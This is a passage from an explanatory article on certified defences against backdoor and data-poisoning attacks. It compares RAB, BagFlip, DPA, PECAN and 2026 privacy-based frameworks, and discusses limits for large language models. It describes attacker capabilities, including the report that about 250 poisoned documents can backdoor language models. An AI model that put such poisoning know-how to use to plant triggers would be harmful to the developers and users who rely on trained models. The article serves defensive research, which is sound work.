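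The last step uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller cases, because checking every possible set of neighbours would be infeasible. Suppose one spam email has a 50% chance of being closer than the candidate for third place, and another has a 20% chance. After the first email, the probabilities of having zero or one closer spam email are both 0.5. Adding the second gives 0.4 for zero, 0.5 for one and 0.1 for two. The algorithm updates these probabilities for each further email. Because the noise on each email is independent, it can handle each class separately and multiply the probabilities.

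The running time is of order K^(2+C) · n² · L · C, where n is the number of training examples and C is the number of classes. It grows quadratically with n and exponentially with C. With K = 3, the factor K^(2+C) is 81 for two classes and 531,441 for ten. When K = 1, a faster version takes time proportional to n.

Because the vote shares are exact, the certificate no longer has a 0.1% chance of error from sampling. The calculation is exact for a classifier that sorts distances into levels, a slight simplification of the usual classifier. Weber and colleagues used 200 levels.

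With K = 3, certifying one input took 2.5 seconds. That was two to three times faster than the neural-network version of RAB on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10, but much slower than a prediction without a certificate. The time doesn't depend on the number of input features, but it grows with the square of the training set's size. If the timing used the same 60 MNIST images as the other experiments, certifying one input with the full 60,000 would take a million times longer, or about a month.

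RAB did well on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, each represented by 57 numbers. Benign accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 98.7% without RAB. Certified accuracy on the fooling emails was 36.4% for the one-pixel trigger (here, a change to one feature), 33.3% for the four-feature trigger and 41.7% for the blended pattern. Empirical robust accuracy was between 50% and 58%, while the four other defences that Weber and colleagues could adapt reached at most 11.2%.

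However, there may have been very few fooling emails. All six of RAB's percentages match, to within rounding, what 11 or 12 emails would give. For example, 41.7% is five out of 12, and 36.4% is four out of 11. A lead based on so few cases would be weak evidence. Results from a support vector machine, another simple classifier, provide some support. Using the sampled version of RAB, Weber and colleagues certified 30% to 33% of fooling inputs on Spambase and 17% to 26% on two other tabular datasets.

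The nearest-neighbour version performs badly on raw images because pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing. Its benign accuracy was 77% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10, and its certified accuracy was below 2% on both.

The obvious remedy is to use a neural network to turn each image into a short list of features and compare those instead. When Weber and colleagues did this, certified accuracy rose to 18–19% on MNIST and 10–12% on CIFAR-10. But once the noise has passed through a network, the distances no longer follow a known distribution, so the exact algorithm doesn't apply and the defender has to go back to sampling.

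## Gaps in the guarantee, later methods and large models

RAB's certificate leaves the attacker's false labels in the comparison, and it doesn't link the prediction for a marked photograph to the prediction for the same photograph unmarked. A month before RAB appeared, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) presented a method that covers both in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. It treats the training pixels, the training labels and the test image as one long list of values and adds noise to all of them. Weber and colleagues present RAB as the first certification process against backdoor attacks, but this earlier paper seems to contradict that claim.

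### Labels and the trigger on the test input

Gaussian noise doesn't work for labels, because there is nothing halfway between "horse" and "airplane". Wang and colleagues therefore keep each value with probability 0.9 and otherwise replace it with another allowed value at random. Their certificate guarantees that, whatever the size of the changes, the prediction is the same as it would be without the attack if the attacker altered no more than a certain number of training pixels, training labels and test pixels in total.

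They tested this on handwritten 1s and 7s with every pixel reduced to black or white, training 10,000 small networks on noisy copies of 100 images. For 36% of the test images, they could guarantee a correct answer under any two changes. But even the simplest backdoor with a false label requires three changes, to one pixel of a training image, that image's label, and one pixel of a test image.

The method could not certify three changes at this noise level. The proof requires the winning class to have about 99.4% of the votes to certify two changes and 99.93% to certify three, and even 10,000 unanimous models can't quite establish a share that high with 99.9% confidence. Wang and colleagues concluded that the approach was feasible in theory but that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

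Two years later, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni's *BagFlip* combined this kind of noise with bagging, which trains each model on a small random sample of the data. Each sample leaves out most of the poisoned examples. If an attacker poisons 600 of 60,000 images and each model trains on a bag of 100, the average bag contains one poisoned image and 37% of bags contain none. To mask the poison that does get through, BagFlip randomly flips features and labels in the bag, and features of the test input.

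The attacker in this scheme can alter up to r training examples, changing at most s features, or s − 1 features and the label, in each. The attacker can also change s features of the test input. The certificate compares the prediction for the marked input after poisoned training with the prediction for the unmarked input after honest training. For the horse photograph, this is the guarantee a user would want.

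The proof again uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, but there are too many possible noisy bags to enumerate. Zhang and colleagues therefore group the bags by how many poisoned examples a bag contains and by how many more of its values differ from the clean data than from the poisoned data. All bags in a group have the same likelihood ratio. For bags of k examples with d features each, the number of groups is proportional to k²d, which is small enough for a computer to handle.

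Zhang and colleagues call the certificates from RAB and from Wang and colleagues "practically ineffective due to the curse of dimensionality". That is a fair description of RAB on large datasets, but the explanation is imprecise, because the number of pixels doesn't appear in RAB's certified radius. The certificate weakens because the noise has to mask the changes to all r poisoned examples at once, and the combined size of those changes grows with √r.

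### Limiting the number of poisoned examples

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, needs no limit on trigger size. DPA divides the training data into partitions using a fixed rule, such as a hash of each example, then trains one model on each partition and takes a vote among the models. Each example can influence only the model trained on its partition, regardless of its trigger size or label.

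Suppose 70 of 100 models vote "horse" and 30 vote "airplane". Each corrupted partition can switch at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 40 by two. The prediction therefore survives 19 corrupted partitions, but 20 can tie the vote. This means it survives 19 inserted examples but only nine replaced ones, because a replacement can corrupt two partitions by removing an example from one and putting the new version in another.

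This certificate involves no sampling, so it has no error rate. The 100 models together also process each training example once per pass, whereas a RAB ensemble of the same size processes it 100 times. However, each model learns from only 1% of the data, which would be 500 images on CIFAR-10.

By RAB's definition, DPA can defend against backdoor attacks, although Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that can't, because it doesn't allow for changes to the test input. If the marked photograph is treated as a fixed input, DPA guarantees that the prediction would have been the same after honest training. Its guarantee also restores the original labels, which RAB's does not. DPA is more useful than RAB to a defender who can bound the number of poisoned examples but doesn't know how strong the trigger is.

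PECAN, a 2023 method also by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, also protects against changes to the test input. It trains models on separate partitions and applies an existing evasion certificate to each model's answer. If a small change to the test input might flip a vote, PECAN treats that vote as attacker-controlled. In the example above, suppose ten of the 70 "horse" votes lack an evasion certificate. The attacker might flip all ten, cutting the lead from 40 to 20, so PECAN could guarantee the prediction against only nine corrupted partitions.

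### Two frameworks from 2026

Each of these methods needed a separate proof for its kind of noise. Two papers from 2026 give general methods instead. Both use the privacy profile, a quantity from differential privacy, which is the theory of algorithms whose output depends little on any one record. Let P be the distribution of outcomes on one dataset and Q the distribution on another. For each number c, the privacy profile gives the largest value of P(A) − c · Q(A) over all events A. If the profile is small, an event that is rare on one dataset can't be common on the other.

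*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, by Aman Saxena and colleagues, shows that the profile contains the same information as the error curve β\* in RAB's proof. The final test is also the same inequality. But a computer can combine the profiles of different noise sources, such as noise during training and noise on the test image, even when the combined error curve has no usable formula.

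Saxena and colleagues apply this to two training methods, DP-SGD and DPA, and add Gaussian noise to the test image in both cases. DP-SGD is the standard form of differentially private training, which Weber and colleagues had also tried. Here the proof uses its privacy guarantee. With DPA, an attacker who corrupts R of N partitions controls a fraction R/N of the votes outright and has to overcome the test noise to change the rest.

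In Saxena and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker can add or remove a limited number of training examples and also shift the test image by a limited L2 distance. One MNIST experiment is closer to RAB's setting. In it, the attacker can change some training images by a bounded L2 amount each and the test image by up to 0.2, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to the training images and trains with DP-SGD. Saxena and colleagues compared their certificates with DPA and with an earlier privacy-based analysis, but not with RAB, so we can't tell from their results which of the two methods is stronger.

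They also found that the proof in that earlier analysis wrongly assumed changing many training examples could not affect an update more than changing one could.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, by Evan Rose and Alina Oprea, directly compares its method with RAB. Rose and Oprea draw a random bag of training examples, add noise to the features, optionally flip some labels, and add noise to the test image. The defender sets separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the trigger on the test input.

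Their experiment on the digits 1 and 7 shows why the bags matter. The training set has 13,007 images, and each bag holds 100. The trigger has norm 1 in both training and test images, and the noise scale is 1 in one of the two settings. The table gives how far the attacker moves the data in each method, including the test trigger, in standard deviations of the noise.

| Poisoned images | Share of the training set | Distance for the whole dataset (RAB) | Poisoned images in an average bag | Distance for such a bag |
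|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.5% | 8.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 130 | 1% | 11.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 260 | 2% | 16.2 | 2 | 1.7 |

Even when all 10,000 models agree, RAB can certify a distance of at most about 3.2, so it can cover fewer than ten poisoned images here.

The number of poisoned images varies between bags, so Rose and Oprea average the profile over the possible numbers. With 2% poisoned and c = 50, the average is about 0.057. If 99.8% of models vote "horse" on the received data, then all other votes make up at most 0.057 + 50 × 0.002, or about 16%, on the clean data, and the prediction is safe. The method uses the whole profile because the simplest version of the bound, with c = 1, would fail here. It would allow the vote shares to differ by 59 percentage points.

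In the experiment, Rose and Oprea certified more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training set poisoned, while RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% was poisoned. The attack didn't change the labels. Both methods trained networks from scratch on a large untrusted dataset, so the result doesn't conflict with the 24% that Weber and colleagues certified when fine-tuning on 60 images.

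The bags also reduce computation. One pass over 10,000 bags of 100 images processes a million images, compared with 130 million for 10,000 full copies of the dataset. Rose and Oprea trained the bagged models for ten times as many passes, but this still took only about a thirteenth of the computation needed for the full copies.

RAB's way of measuring the attack works better when the attacker alters every training image but keeps the total change small, because its limit is on the combined size of the changes. Sampling doesn't help against this attacker, since every image in every bag is poisoned. Rose and Oprea's framework can also handle this case, but only by dropping the bags and reproducing RAB's certificate.

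Their experiments also indicate how much it helps to know the trigger's size. On MNIST, limiting the trigger's norm to 1 gave much larger certificates than plain bagging, which allows triggers of any size. At a norm of 2, the advantage had almost vanished. Plain bagging simply treats a prediction as safe if the winning class's lead is more than twice the probability that a bag contains any poisoned example. A defender who expects a clearly visible trigger may as well use that rule without altering the features.

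Certifying against false labels remains difficult. BagFlip flips features and labels with the same distribution, so it can't certify against relabelling when, for example, pixels have two possible values and labels have ten. Rose and Oprea remove that restriction, but label noise improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes. In classifying 1s and 7s, it extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set. A training image has hundreds of pixels but only one label, so randomizing the label destroys much more of what the model needs to learn than randomizing pixels does.

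### RAB on all of CIFAR-10

The same calculation applies to CIFAR-10, where Weber and colleagues poisoned 5% of 50 fine-tuning images. If an attacker poisoned 5% of the full training set, r would be 2,500. With σ = 0.2 and 1,000 unanimous models, the combined radius is 0.49, so the radius for each trigger is at most 0.49/√2,500, or about 0.01. That is a tenth of the trigger size in the original experiments.

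To certify a trigger of norm 0.1, the defender would need a noise scale of about 2. The typical noise on a pixel would then be twice the difference between black and white, and all the models would still have to agree. At a noise scale of σ = 0.2, the limit for that trigger is 24 poisoned images, or only 0.05% of the full dataset.

For a fixed share of poisoned data, the radius per trigger is inversely proportional to the square root of the dataset's size, so ten times as much data reduces the radius to about a third.

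### Large language models

Training is the first obstacle to applying RAB to a large language model. RAB would need hundreds or thousands of complete training runs on the untrusted data, and developers can do very few runs at the largest scale. Bagging and partitioning reduce the computation by training each model on a small part of the data, but a language model's abilities depend heavily on how much data it is trained on.

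*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated training that an ensemble requires. It computes bounds on how a model could behave after training on manipulated data, without changing the model or the learning algorithm. The bounds cover backdoors and other poisoning, with or without a limit on the size of the changes. This doesn't by itself show that useful bounds are possible for a model with billions of parameters.

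Fine-tuning is a more realistic use, but the certificate then covers only the fine-tuning data. RAB's theorem holds for any base classifier, including one fine-tuned from a network that already has a backdoor. If an attacker planted a trigger in the pretraining data, all the fine-tuned copies might respond to it the same way. RAB could then certify the attacker's chosen prediction by a wide margin, and the certificate would still be valid. Saxena and colleagues also start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so their certificates have the same limit.

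The third obstacle is text. A trigger in an image has an L2 norm because pixels are numbers. A trigger in a document might be a rare word or an ordinary phrase, and there is no natural distance between the document with and without it. A defender could measure distances between the vectors a model uses to represent words, but the model learns those vectors during training. Voting is also harder because two language models rarely write the same paragraph, whereas image classifiers choose from a short list of classes.

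Some certified defences for text instead measure a trigger's size in words. TextGuard, published in 2024, uses a hash to sort words into groups and splits every training text by group, so each classifier in an ensemble receives only the words in its own group. A trigger of a few words can appear in only a few groups, and the other classifiers can outvote the ones that receive it. Counting words is a workable way to measure trigger size in text, but TextGuard is designed for classification, such as judging whether a review is positive, not for generating text. CROWD, by Sun, Sen and Ruan (also 2024), adapts randomized smoothing to language tasks.

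The √r penalty depends on how many documents an attacker needs to poison. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly changed with model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest.

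If r stays at 250, RAB's radius no longer shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 1,000 unanimous models it would be about 0.16σ per trigger. But 250 poisoned examples were enough for an attack, and an attacker could add more. Fixing r also does not reduce the compute needed for training, extend the guarantee to pretraining data or provide an L2 norm for text.

DPA doesn't need a norm, but 250 inserted documents could corrupt 250 partitions. To certify against them, a defender would need more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data.
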